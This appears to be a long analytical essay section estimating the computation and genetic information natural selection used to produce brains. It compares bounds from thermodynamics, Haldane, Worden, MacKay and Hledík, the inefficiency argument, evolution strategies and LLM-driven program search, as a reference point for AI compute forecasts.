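### Measuring efficiency with a brain

Ahuja and Schmidt thought the Landauer limit was too generous and used the efficiency of a human instead. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy supply by the energy a person uses per FLOP. Counting only the brain's energy use gives 6e40 FLOP, and counting all the food the body uses gives about 2e40. Ahuja and Schmidt present both as upper bounds on the computation in evolution, because a human surely gets more FLOP from a joule than the average patch of sunlit ground does. They suggest that readers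 who accept the method use the lower figure instead of Cotra's 1e41.

The method Ahuja and Schmidt describe gives totals much higher than 6e40 FLOP. The Earth absorbed about 4e33 joules in the last billion years. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule, so the total would be 2e47 FLOP. If we count the 100 watts a body uses to support that brain, the figure falls to 1e13 FLOP per joule and the total to 4e46. For the total to be as low as 6e40, a human brain would have to perform only about 3e8 FLOP/s, but the lowest estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt quote from Carlsmith's report is 1e12. Either they counted far less energy than they describe or they made an arithmetic error. They posted their summary as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked.

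Even with the arithmetic corrected, the result is a weaker kind of bound than Landauer's, because it depends on how much computation a brain performs. Ahuja and Schmidt quote estimates from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s, and the total scales in proportion. The highest estimate is what 20 watts would allow at the Landauer limit if each FLOP erased one bit, so using it means relying again on the limit they wanted to replace.

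The method also assumes that other animals don't get much more computation from a joule than humans do. This holds for at least the fruit fly, which uses about 1e-5 watts. At 1 FLOP/s for each of its 50 million connections, its whole body gets about 5e12 FLOP from a joule, half as much as a human body does. But if molecular operations count as computation, a brain's efficiency doesn't set an upper limit, because a joule is enough to add 3e18 amino acids to proteins.

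For neural computation, though, their idea works well if we replace all the sunlight with the energy that animals used. If animals used 5 per cent of the energy available to life that doesn't photosynthesise, they used about 1e29 joules over the last billion years. That would be enough for 1e42 FLOP at the efficiency of the human body, or 5e41 at that of the fly. Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP is well below both limits, and at the efficiency of a human brain it would take only 2 per cent of the animals' energy.

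The top of the earlier range, 1e45 FLOP, is too high to be physically plausible. At the brain's efficiency, it would take 2e31 joules, about ten times as much energy as all non-photosynthesising life, including microbes and fungi, used in that time. That figure assumed that each of 1e25 neurons, mostly in insects, did as much computation as a human neuron, but the biosphere couldn't have supplied enough energy for that many human neurons. The calculation still depends on Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain and on a rough figure for animals' share of the energy, so 1e41 to 1e44 FLOP is a reasonable range for all animal brains.

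### What the limits can't show

These ceilings all limit the supply of operations, but they don't establish how many the search needed. A lifeless planet in Earth's orbit could absorb as much sunlight and have the same sunlight ceiling, even though no natural selection would occur there. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) separates limits set by a computer's physical material from mathematical limits, such as how many steps a problem takes as it grows. The difficulty of finding a design for a brain is a mathematical limit. Natural selection might have succeeded with a billionth of the available energy, or it might usually fail even with a billion times as much.

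The ceilings don't limit the computation needed for a rerun either. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy supply might not be enough to run a faithful simulation of the Earth. An *E. coli* cell, for example, uses about 3.6e-9 joules in an hour, while the atom-by-atom simulation of that hour needs 2e32 FLOP. Even if each FLOP erased only one bit, at the Landauer limit, the computer would release about 6e11 joules, more than 1e20 times the energy the cell used. Reversible computing could reduce that in principle, but nobody has built a reversible computer anywhere near the necessary scale.

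The counts of neural computation have the same problem. Simulating 1e25 neurons for a billion years with the most detailed model takes about 3e51 FLOP. That is nearly a hundred times as many operations as the number of bits the animals could have erased with their 1e29 joules, which is at most 3.5e49 even if their whole bodies had worked at the Landauer limit. The simulation has to calculate the voltage in thousands of compartments of each neuron, while in a real neuron the voltage arises physically, without any arithmetic.

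## Measure how much information selection put into the genome

Operations, joules and lives measure what went into the search. Its output is the genome, which we can measure in bits. The 3.1 billion bases of the human genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, but selection determined only part of that. If a base has no effect on reproduction, mutation and chance determine which of the four possible bases it is.

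### Count only the bits that selection chose

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define genetic information by comparing evolution with and without selection. Imagine rerunning a population's history many times under each condition, and add up over all possible outcomes:

information = sum of P × log2(P ÷ Q)

Here P is an outcome's probability with selection, and Q is its probability without selection. A site holds two bits if it always ends up with the same base under selection but would be equally likely to end up with any of the four bases without it. A site with two possible bases holds only 0.08 bits if selection raises the better base's probability from a half to two thirds.

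Such weak preferences can still add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait influenced by 1,000 sites, each holding about 0.09 bits. Together the sites held 88 bits and moved the trait far outside the range that chance would produce.

Biologists estimate how much of a real genome is under selection by comparing species and looking for DNA that has changed less than chance would predict. Hledík and colleagues say that less than 15 per cent of the human genome shows detectable selection, citing a 2014 study that estimated 8.2 per cent. The Zoonomia project, which compared the genomes of 240 mammal species, estimated in 2023 that the share is at least 10.7 per cent. Ten per cent of the human genome, at two bits per base, is about 6e8 bits, or 75 megabytes.

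That figure could be too high or too low. Hledík and colleagues think conserved DNA probably holds less than two bits per base, because different sequences can often do the same job. But the rest of the genome may hold a lot of information in preferences too weak to detect at individual sites. Baum's estimate of 80 million bits is about a seventh of the working figure.

### The genome can't list the brain's connections

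A human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 connections among about 1e11 neurons. Identifying one neuron out of 1e11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each connection goes would need at least 3.7e15 bits, about 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a full list would take less than 60,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 2e8 bits.

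A large brain's genome must therefore contain rules for wiring rather than a list of connections. A rule might make one type of neuron connect to a second type nearby but not to a third, or strengthen a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. A single rule can apply to billions of connections, while chance and experience determine the details. Selection produced instructions for growing a brain that trains itself, and each person's brain then acquires far more information than the genome contains.

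### Haldane's cost of selection

Selection changes a population only when some organisms leave fewer offspring than others, and every species has a limited number of offspring to lose. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a limit on the speed of evolution in 1957. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane’s Dilemma*, explains the reasoning with a population of 1,000 organisms that each have one copy of the genome. One of them has a new, better version of a gene, and the others leave 1 per cent fewer offspring. In the first generation, selection eliminates about ten organisms. Over all the generations until every organism has the new version, the total is:

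cost = ln(1 ÷ starting frequency) = ln 1,000 = 6.9

This means 6.9 times the population, or 6,900 selective deaths, counting failure to reproduce as a death. A bigger advantage doesn't change the total, because it causes more deaths in each generation but the replacement takes fewer generations.

Animals have two copies of most genes, and the old version of a gene can hide the new one's benefit, so more animals must die before the new version replaces the old. Haldane took the typical number of deaths to be 30 times the population size. If a mammal species can lose 10 per cent of each generation to selection, one replacement takes 300 generations. Nelson allows at most 500,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That is enough for about 3,300 replacements in the two lineages combined, whereas the two genomes differ at about 30 million bases.

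If Haldane was right, most of those differences must have spread by chance. Nelson reports that this cost was the main reason the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed his neutral theory, which holds that most changes in DNA spread by chance.

Haldane's 10 per cent was a guess, and his calculation also counts the deaths needed for each replacement separately. Nelson defends the separate counting with an example. Suppose that better versions of 10,000 genes are spreading at once, that each worse version reduces an animal's offspring by 1 per cent, and that a typical animal still has the worse version of 1,000 of them. An animal with every better version would have to leave over 23,000 times as many offspring as the typical one, which no mammal could do.

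But no such animal would exist. If the genes are inherited independently, the number of worse versions an animal has typically differs from the average by only about 30. The best animal among 10,000 would still have about 885 and would need only about three times the typical number of offspring. One animal's failure to reproduce can also remove worse versions of many genes at once, so it can contribute to many replacements.

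### From deaths to bits

Haldane's cost is already a quantity of information in different units. A new version that starts in one organism out of 1,000 and ends up in all of them has gained log2 1,000, or about ten bits, and dividing 6.9 by ln 2 gives the same number. Kimura made the connection in 1961. If only a fraction of the offspring survive to reproduce, this reasoning gives an upper limit of:

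bits per generation = log2(1 ÷ fraction that survives)

If two of a couple's four children survive, selection can add at most one bit of information to the genome in that generation. If two of 16 survive, the limit is three bits. Haldane's figure of a 10 per cent loss gives only 0.15 bits.

Robert Worden published a similar limit in 1995 and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). His limit is log2(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per couple. He measures information in the organisms' traits instead of their DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species gains one bit.

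All traits share this limit, so bits used for the immune system aren't available for the brain. The limit applies only to the long-term average, so evolution can exceed it for a short time. For example, moles that had lost their eyes but kept the genes for them could regain the whole organ within a few generations. Worden argues that the limit also holds with sexual reproduction, though he admits his proof isn't rigorous.

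### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999. He treated the genome as a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness as the number of good ones. In his model, the population doubles each generation and then the fitter half survives.

In a population of random 10,000-bit genomes, the average organism has 5,000 good bits, with a typical spread of 50. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 40. If the organisms reproduce by copying themselves, the survivors are now more alike, and further progress depends on new mutations. MacKay found that such a population gains about one bit per generation. Sex mixes the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next round can gain nearly as much as the first. Both the spread and the gain are proportional to the square root of the number of bits in the genome. For a genome of 1e8 bits,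 the gain is around 10,000 good bits per generation.

By Hledík and colleagues' definition, the forty good bits gained in the first generation add only about half a bit of information across the whole genome, because each site's chance of being good rises only from 50 to 50.4 per cent. Information grows with the square of the shift from 50 per cent, so later generations add far more. The population needs roughly 200 to 250 generations to make nearly all 10,000 bits good, which is an average of 40 to 50 bits of information per generation. MacKay's square-root rule therefore holds on average over the whole run, though it overestimates the information gained at the start.

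Worden rejects the model because it treats fitness as a sum. He thinks fitness is more like a product, in which one zero makes the whole product zero, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme doesn't work. But multiplication alone doesn't invalidate MacKay's result. Ranking organisms by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, and selection in MacKay's model depends only on the order. Worden's objection is stronger where one error is fatal, or where a change helps only in combination with others, since sex can break up good combinations as well as create them.

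Worden also gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and evolves in ten stages. Each stage adds four bits and a 2 per cent advantage, and takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The organ therefore takes 1,300 generations to evolve, at a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This rate is right only if each stage has to wait for the one before. If the stages are useful independently, sex allows all ten to spread at the same time and then combines them, which would make the process up to ten times faster, although Worden says he can't think of a way for sex to speed up the spreading.

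MacKay's model also overestimates the gain because it assumes that the fitter half always survives. In nature, a very fit animal can die in a flood. Such luck reduces the gain but doesn't remove the advantage of sex. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised MacKay's models because the difference between sexual and asexual reproduction also bears on whether genetic algorithms are more powerful than hill climbing by random changes.

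### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Selection also has to protect what it has already learned, because mutation keeps damaging it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, popularised the one-bit limit and tried to use it to calculate how much useful DNA a mammal could have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, reasoned as follows:

1. Mammals lose roughly half their offspring to selection, which supplies one bit per generation.
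2. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death, whether its effect is large or small, since a milder mutation spreads to more animals before it kills one.
3. Copying errors occur at about 1e-8 per base per generation, so a genome with 1e8 useful bases gets about one harmful mutation per generation.
4. Selection can't remove them any faster, so useful DNA is limited to 1e8 bases, or 25 megabytes.

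Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his argument, but the result wasn't what he expected. Wei Dai, a programmer who joined the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of useful DNA scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of 0.005 per site, Yudkowsky's argument predicts that selection can maintain about 200 useful sites, but in Wei Dai's run a population of 1,000 kept about 947 useful sites out of 1,000.

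The mistake is in the last step. Yudkowsky explains in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that even if each mutation has to be removed by a death, one death can remove several mutations. Suppose that animals have 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of ten. If the half with the most mutations fails to reproduce, the survivors average about 92. Each child can then have about eight new mutations, instead of one, without the population getting worse.

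If the entire human genome were useful, each child would have about 60 new harmful mutations. Under the simulation's assumptions, selection would remove harmful mutations as fast as they arose once each person carried between 5,000 and 6,000, or about one per million bases. Those assumptions include perfect ranking, random mating and mutations that do equal harm, so the calculation doesn't make it likely that the whole genome is useful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still thinks some limit exists, partly because the human genome has only about 25,000 protein-coding genes.

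### A more general limit

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit on accumulation that doesn't assume additive fitness or a particular kind of selection:

most bits gained per generation = k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is the number of selected parents per child, which is one without sex and up to two with it. C measures how unequal reproduction is. It is the average of w × log2 w over the population, where w is an organism's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. If half the organisms are expected to have twice the average number of offspring and the other half none, C is one bit. The older one-bit limit therefore corresponds to C alone, and the general limit is up to 2N times higher.

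The factor of N makes sense because selection picks parents for every child. Wei Dai similarly noted in 2007 that choosing which 500 of 1,000 organisms survive takes nearly 1,000 bits, because there is one yes-or-no decision for each organism.

A population can get close to the higher limit only if selection at each site is weak. If a new mutation appears in one organism out of 1,000 and only that organism reproduces, the mutation takes over in one generation. C is then about ten bits and the population gains about ten bits, or one bit per unit of C. Under weak selection, the mutation spreads slowly and erratically, as it might have by chance, but is slightly more likely to take over. This can yield up to N bits per unit of C. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden got much stricter limits because they left chance out of their models.

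Maintaining information follows a similar pattern. At a mutation rate of 1e-8, strong selection can maintain about 7e7 bits per unit of C, which is close to Yudkowsky's bound. Weak selection with free recombination can maintain about 1e12 in a population of 10,000. Hledík and colleagues conclude that genome size or something else is probably a tighter constraint.

They also estimate how fast information could accumulate in our own lineage. For a sexually reproducing population with an effective size of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, they get at most 600 bits per generation, or 6e8 bits in a million generations. (They say this requires a variance in relative fitness of 0.018, but by their own formula it should be about 0.04.) They don't think evolution went this fast, since some selection was strong and some reversed direction. Useful mutations are also rare and easily lost. *Evolutions Are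 Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives a rule by which a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population.

### Compare the limits with the genome

Winfield's inputs give about 1.25e9 generations since our ancestors became multicellular. Multiplying by each limit gives the most information that selection could have added in that time:

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total bits | Compared with 6e8 bits |
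|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane's 10 per cent loss | 0.15 | 1.9e8 | a third |
| Half the offspring survive | 1 | 1.25e9 | twice |
| Hledík and colleagues, for 10,000 organisms | 600 | 7.5e11 | 1,250 times |

With Winfield's count of generations, a limit of one bit per generation just allows for the 6e8 bits, but 60 per cent of those generations come from his assumption that early mammals reproduced at ten weeks. Worden estimates only 100 million generations in the past half billion years, which at one bit each could have added a sixth of the 6e8 bits.

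This is consistent with even the strict limit, because multicellular life inherited information from its single-celled ancestors. LUCA's genome could already hold about 5 million bits, and those ancestors had billions of generations to add more. Gene duplication also adds useful DNA. When a gene is duplicated and the copy evolves a slightly different function, the genome gains thousands of useful bases, but selection had to choose only the few that changed. Counting bases under selection can therefore overstate how many bits selection supplied.

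Worden uses his limit to estimate how much of this information went into the brain. If a tenth of a bit per generation went to the nervous system, 100 million generations would give at most 10 million bits for the design of any animal's brain. The human brain grew mostly in the past 2 million years. Worden counts this as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. A more realistic count is 100,000 generations of 20 years. At a tenth of a bit each, these would have added 10,000 bits, or 0.1% of the 10 million.

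He allows for a few per cent and concludes that human brains mainly have more of the circuits found in other primates. He may be right, but the speed limit doesn't prove it, because at 600 bits per generation the maximum for the same period is 60 million bits for the whole body.

### Operations per bit

The low end of Lloyd and Reilly's count for the history of life is 1e50 operations. Dividing it by the information under selection in the human genome gives:

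1e50 operations ÷ 6e8 bits = 1.7e41 operations per bit

This ratio greatly overstates how wasteful natural selection was, because the same operations also produced every other species. If ten million living species each have ten million bits that no other species shares, selection has put at least 1e14 bits into genomes, and the ratio falls to 1e36. Both inputs are rough guesses. Counting extinct species, which greatly outnumber living ones, would lower the ratio further.

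Counting only our own ancestors excludes the evolution of other lineages, such as oak trees. Winfield's corrected energy total, which is probably much too low, converts to about 5e39 operations, or 8e30 per bit. His inputs also give 2.2e13 ancestors since multicellular life began, or about 37,000 per bit.

Even a correct count for the lineage would combine selection that added information with selection that only preserved it. A well-adapted population may gain no new information for a million years while selection continues to remove harmful mutations. Our ancestors also gained information that later became useless and decayed, such as defences against parasites that no longer exist. The numerator includes the operations that produced this information, but today's genome no longer contains it.

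## Judge the claim that evolution is an inefficient learner

A figure of 1e36 operations per bit could mean that natural selection learns badly, or that the problem is hard and even a cleverer method would need a large share of those operations. Critics blame the method. They argue that natural selection has almost no knowledge content, meaning information about the problem that a search already holds and can use to pick its next candidate.

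### The case against natural selection

Mutations don't become more likely because an animal needs them. Once a mutation has occurred, the animal's whole life supplies little more feedback than the number of offspring it leaves. A mouse that fails to hear an owl and a mouse that drowns in a flood both stop reproducing, and the genome doesn't record why. Populations have no record of failed mutations either, so a mutation that killed an embryo a thousand generations ago can occur again and kill another.

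Yudkowsky puts numbers on the slowness in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. In a population of a million, a particular copying error turns up about once in a hundred generations. If it gives a 1 per cent advantage, it has a 2 per cent chance of spreading each time, so the average wait for a success is about 5,000 generations. It then needs time to reach everyone:

generations to spread = 2 × ln(population) ÷ advantage = 2 × 13.8 ÷ 0.01 = 2,763

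Together that is nearly 8,000 generations, or about 155,000 years for a species with 20-year generations. Many such mutations can spread at the same time, but not if one depends on another. Suppose mutation B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to animals that have mutation A. When 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Once everyone has A, B's chance rises to 10 per cent. A programmer, by contrast, can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and learn from a single failed test.

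The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a different reason in a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *A theory of why evolution is a slow process*. Many genes work in several organs, and most are already close to the best they can be, so a change that helps the heart pump blood will probably make the same gene work slightly worse in the brain. Minsky thought major advances come more often from copying a gene, which leaves the original to do its old job while the copy changes.

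Shulman and Bostrom add reasons why natural selection, which never aimed at intelligence, would be slow to produce it. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and those drawbacks can outweigh the benefit of smarter behaviour. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Populations also get stuck on designs that no small change improves. An engineer could get past these by accepting temporarily worse designs or setting a series of gradually harder tests. Natural selection also makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid all these problems fairly easily.

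### What the avoidable waste could be worth

If an engineer could save the 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom consider possible, Cotra's evolution anchor of 1e41 FLOP would shrink to 1e36, 1e31 or 1e16 FLOP. The last figure is far too low for a system that needs as much computation as a brain, since it would cover only ten seconds of one human brain's activity at Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s.

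A search has to test its winning design at least once. If that test covers fifteen years of growing up, it takes about 5e23 FLOP, so the search can't save more than 17 orders of magnitude on the anchor. A shorter test, or a design that needs less computation than a brain, would allow a larger saving. A saving of 25 orders makes more sense if measured from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3e51 FLOP, where it would leave 3e26 FLOP.

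Some items on their list would probably help little. If nine in ten mutations were lethal, skipping them would cut the number of candidates tenfold but save much less computation, because most embryos carrying them die before they have a brain to simulate. Aiming at intelligence might help more. If the nervous system received a tenth of all selection, as Worden supposed, directing all selection at it would speed up the search by at most a factor of ten. If its share were one in a thousand, the limit would be a factor of a thousand.

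Those savings add up to a few orders of magnitude. Larger savings would have to come from shorter tests or better guesses about what to try next, and the value of better guesses depends on the problem.

### Baum's reply

Baum accepts that mutation is blind but denies that the search as a whole was blind. Since far too few creatures have lived for brute force to work, he concludes that the genome must be organised so that small random changes have a decent chance of producing something that works. On this view, much of what natural selection learned is a good way of encoding animals in the genome, which makes later mutations more likely to be useful.

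But ruling out brute force doesn't show that stored structure explains evolution's success. The problem might have been easy for any method that improves designs step by step, or Earth might have been very lucky. Baum's explanation and the claim that the problem was easy each need separate evidence.

### When natural selection can keep partial successes

In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) answer the objection that random mutation would need far more time than the Earth has had. They model the easy case as guessing an unknown word, and compare two ways of doing it. If the word has ten letters from an alphabet of four, like a short stretch of DNA, someone who guesses the whole word afresh each time needs 4^10 rounds on average, or about a million. Someone who finds out after each round which letters are right, keeps them and guesses only the others needs about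 ten or eleven rounds.

For a word of L letters from an alphabet of K, the second method takes on average:

rounds = (ln L + 0.577) ÷ ln(K ÷ (K − 1)) + 0.5

The length enters only through its logarithm, so doubling the ten-letter word adds between two and three rounds.

In Wilf and Ewens's biological example, a species has to replace 20,000 genes with better versions. They assume a million births a year, which gives each gene about 250 new mutations. If one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement, each gene gets an improvement about every 40 years, so K is 40 and a round is one year. The formula gives 414 rounds. Wilf and Ewens give about 390 because they leave out the two small terms. Starting afresh each round would take 40^20,000 rounds, a number with about 32,000 digits.

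It would be absurd for a species to improve every one of its genes in four centuries. The example treats an improvement as permanent the moment it appears, though Wilf and Ewens mention that chance eliminates many of them. With a 1 per cent advantage, only one improvement in fifty spreads, so K rises from 40 to 2,000 and the wait to about 21,000 years. The last improvements then need another 2,763 generations to spread, or 55,000 years at 20 years per generation. The total, about 76,000 years, is still very short. Under Haldane's accounting, in which each replacement uses up its own 300 generations, the same 20,000 changes would take 6 million generations, over a thousand times as long.

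None of these corrections comes close to justifying the brute-force figure. The argument's weak point is its assumption that each better gene helps regardless of what the other genes are doing, which the critics would dispute. If a useful design has no benefit until many changes are in place, selection can't keep the correct letters one at a time.

### When the search becomes hopeless

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies that harder situation, in which a population has to discover a new function and selection favors no sequence over another until one comes within a certain distance of the ideal. The paper examines how the search time grows with the length of the sequence. If it grows exponentially, each added base multiplies the time, and long sequences would take too long to find.

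With four bases, a random sequence matches the ideal at about a quarter of its positions. Suppose a gene of 1,000 bases, a typical length for bacteria, begins to work once just half of its positions match. Only about one random sequence in 1e64 meets this condition. Bacteria that divide every 20 or 30 minutes would go through fewer than 1e14 generations in 3.5 billion years. Even one try for each of the biosphere's 1e40 lives would fall short of 1e64 by 24 orders of magnitude.

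Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the average search time stays exponential even if the population starts a few mutations from the target, because far more mutations lead away from the target than towards it. Many independent populations don't solve the problem when they start far from it. Neither does sex, which shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence.

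They do find a solution, which they call a regeneration process. It requires a steady supply of new starting sequences, each only a few mutations from the target. Most drift away from the target, but eventually one reaches it. Suppose a 1,000-base sequence has three wrong bases and nothing works until all three are right. The first mutation has a 3 in 3,000 chance of correcting one of them, the second has a 2 in 3,000 chance and the third has a 1 in 3,000 chance. The chance of three corrections in a row is about 2 in 10 billion, so success takes roughly 4.5 billion fresh starts, which is not many for bacteria. With ten wrong bases, the number rises to about 1.6e28.

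Gene duplication can supply the fresh starts, which makes Minsky's remark about copying more precise. It also supports part of Baum's case, because in a genome full of working genes, many new functions are only a few mutations away. But Chatterjee and colleagues assume that selection doesn't help along the way, while Wilf and Ewens assume the opposite. Nobody knows how much of the human brain's evolution resembled either model.

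### What a search can learn from a total score

In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who had earlier founded the mathematical theory of learning from examples, asks which problems natural selection could solve in principle, given realistic population sizes and timespans. He treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism responds to many situations, and its score is the average of +1 for every right response and −1 for every wrong one. Evolution in this model can use only the overall scores of competing variants, whereas an ordinary learner can examine individual mistakes.

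This is enough for some problems. Suppose an organism should flee only when there is both a shadow and a noise, and each signal is present half the time, independently of the others. An organism that flees from an irrelevant smell scores 0 on average. One that flees from every shadow scores 0.5, and one that flees only when both signals are present scores 1. Each step towards the right rule raises the score. Valiant proves that evolution can find rules of this type with a moderate number of variants and generations, even when there are many possible signals.

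It can't do the same for parity rules, where the right response depends on whether the number of certain signals present is odd or even. If three signals matter, an organism that tracks two of them scores 0, the same as one that tracks the wrong three. With 50 possible signals there are 2^50 (about 1e15) sets, and the scores don't show which ones are close to correct. A learner that sees individual examples can write each one as an equation about which signals count, and fifty or sixty examples are usually enough to solve for the answer.

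This is the best evidence that poor feedback can enormously increase the computation a learner needs, because the problem is the same and only the feedback differs. But a total score works well for the shadow and the noise. Anyone who argues that natural selection wasted twenty orders of magnitude therefore has to show that intelligence is more like parity than like those two problems. But if it were, evolution would probably have failed to produce it. Valiant suggests that evolution proceeds through a series of stages, each of which brings the next target within reach.

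### Knowledge stored in development

Mutations change DNA at random, but their effect on the body depends on how the embryo develops. A mutation in a growth hormone can lengthen both legs at once, while hardly any mutation lengthens only one. If ten bones each grew longer or shorter at random, all ten would grow longer together in one of 1,024 tries on average, compared with one in two if development links them. These developmental links contain knowledge, even though the mutations themselves are still random.

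Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that natural selection can build up links between traits from past experience, much as a learning system does. It does this by acting on the genes that control development. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes a model in which a gene affects how strongly two traits vary together. If selection repeatedly favours both traits at once, the gene evolves so that they tend to increase together. If it favours one and opposes the other, they come to vary in opposite directions. Later mutations then produce more of the combinations that were useful before.

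According to *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, the mainstream view in the twentieth century was that selection overpowers any bias in the supply of variants. Researchers took more interest in development in the last decades of the century, but mostly as something that held evolution back. They began to consider that it might help evolution only around 2000.

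However, selection can't reward a bias for being useful in the future. *How evolution learns to generalise* treats this as the problem any learning system faces with new cases. A bias helps if the new conditions share structure with the old ones, but can hinder if they don't. Legs of equal length have been useful for hundreds of millions of years, so a bias that links their lengths will probably stay useful. It is much less clear that anything in the development of a fish made good designs for reasoning more likely.

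Critics who call evolution an inefficient learner are right about individual mutations, but they overstate the case if they apply it to the whole process. There was very little knowledge to guide the search at the start and more later. Nobody has measured how many trials that knowledge saved.

### Random changes against calculated ones

With computers, researchers can vary the method while keeping the problem the same. The earlier results with pure mutation and selection were poor. Yampolskiy describes a 2017 system that evolved programs from scratch, taking 5,700 generations to produce one that printed "hi" and 6,057,200 to produce one that printed "I love all humans". Wilf and Ewens's formula suggests that guessing the 17 characters of that sentence directly, and keeping the correct ones, would take about 320 rounds. But the system had to evolve a program that prints the sentence, and one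 changed instruction can spoil everything that follows. The difference reflects the nature of computer code as much as that of selection, which fits Baum's point that a good encoding matters.

Neural networks offer a fairer test, because small changes to their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) usually have small effects. A gradient method calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. For a network with a million parameters, it calculates all million of these effects with a few times the computation of running the network once. An evolution strategy adds random noise to all the parameters, scores many noisy copies and moves towards the ones that did well, so each run yields only one number. In the worst case, an evolution strategy needs about n times as many steps as a gradient method, where n is the number of parameters.

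The measured gap can be much smaller. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari video games. Their evolution strategy needed 3 to 10 times as much experience to match a standard gradient method on most games, but about a third of the computation for a given amount of experience. Both methods learned from game scores, which give little information about which move was the mistake. The result therefore shows that evolution does fairly well when both methods get poor feedback, but not that it would do well against a method given the correct answer for every example.

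The starting point of the search also matters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) adjusted language models with billions of parameters using only 30 noisy copies in each round. These networks had already been trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they could do much of what the task required, so the search began close to its target.

### Letting a language model propose the mutations

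Some newer systems keep the evolutionary loop but replace random mutation with a language model, which reads some of the best programs found so far and writes a modified version. Another program scores each new version, and the good ones become inputs to the next round. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used on the order of a million proposals to find new results in combinatorics. Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) typically needed thousands. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) matched or slightly beat the best known packing of 26 circles into a square after about 150 proposals.

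Knowledge in the proposal step may explain only part of the fall from a million to 150, because the problems were different and the later systems also had better models, better ways of choosing parents and more detailed prompts. The AlphaEvolve paper includes a closer comparison on two problems, in which using only a small language model and leaving everything else unchanged gave worse results. Even a small language model has a lot of programming knowledge, so this comparison measures the value of some extra knowledge rather than the value of having any.

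*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman et al., 2022) provides the cleanest comparison of random mutations with changes written by a language model, because the task and the test were the same for both. Lehman and colleagues put several bugs into a short program that computes parity and counted how often a single mutation fixed all of them. As they added bugs, the success rate of conventional random mutations collapsed, while the language model's fell much less. The program was tiny, though, and the model had probably seen many similar ones in its training data.

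A count of proposals also leaves out the knowledge people supply when they choose the problem, write the scoring program and, often, provide a first solution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that simple methods, such as asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best, matched or beat more elaborate evolutionary systems, so the evolutionary loop added little in these experiments. On mathematical problems, performance depended mainly on how experts had set up the search and what they had put in the prompt.

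Leaving out the computation used to train the model is a bigger omission. Suppose each of ShinkaEvolve's 150 proposals took 10,000 words or word fragments from a model that uses 1e11 parameters at a time. At two FLOP per parameter for each word or fragment, the proposals would take about 3e17 FLOP. Training a leading model of that period took 1e25 FLOP or more, over 30 million times as much. Because the model can be reused for many other problems, it would be unreasonable to count all of its training toward one circle-packing problem. But counting none of it understates the computation behind the result, much as starting evolution's count at the first neurons does.

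## Allow for luck

Every total so far describes one planet, Earth, where the search succeeded. If most planets with the same resources fail, Earth was lucky, and a search that works reliably would need more than Earth used.

### A million planets and one success

Suppose that animals on each of a million planets perform 1e41 FLOP of neural computation, Cotra's figure for Earth, and that human-level intelligence evolves on only one of them. Its inhabitants add up the computation in their own past, get 1e41 FLOP and conclude that 1e41 is enough. But the computation behind that one success was much larger:

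1e41 FLOP × 1e6 planets = 1e47 FLOP

An engineer who reran one planet's history once would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing intelligence. Success would take a million attempts on average, and about 3 million attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of it.

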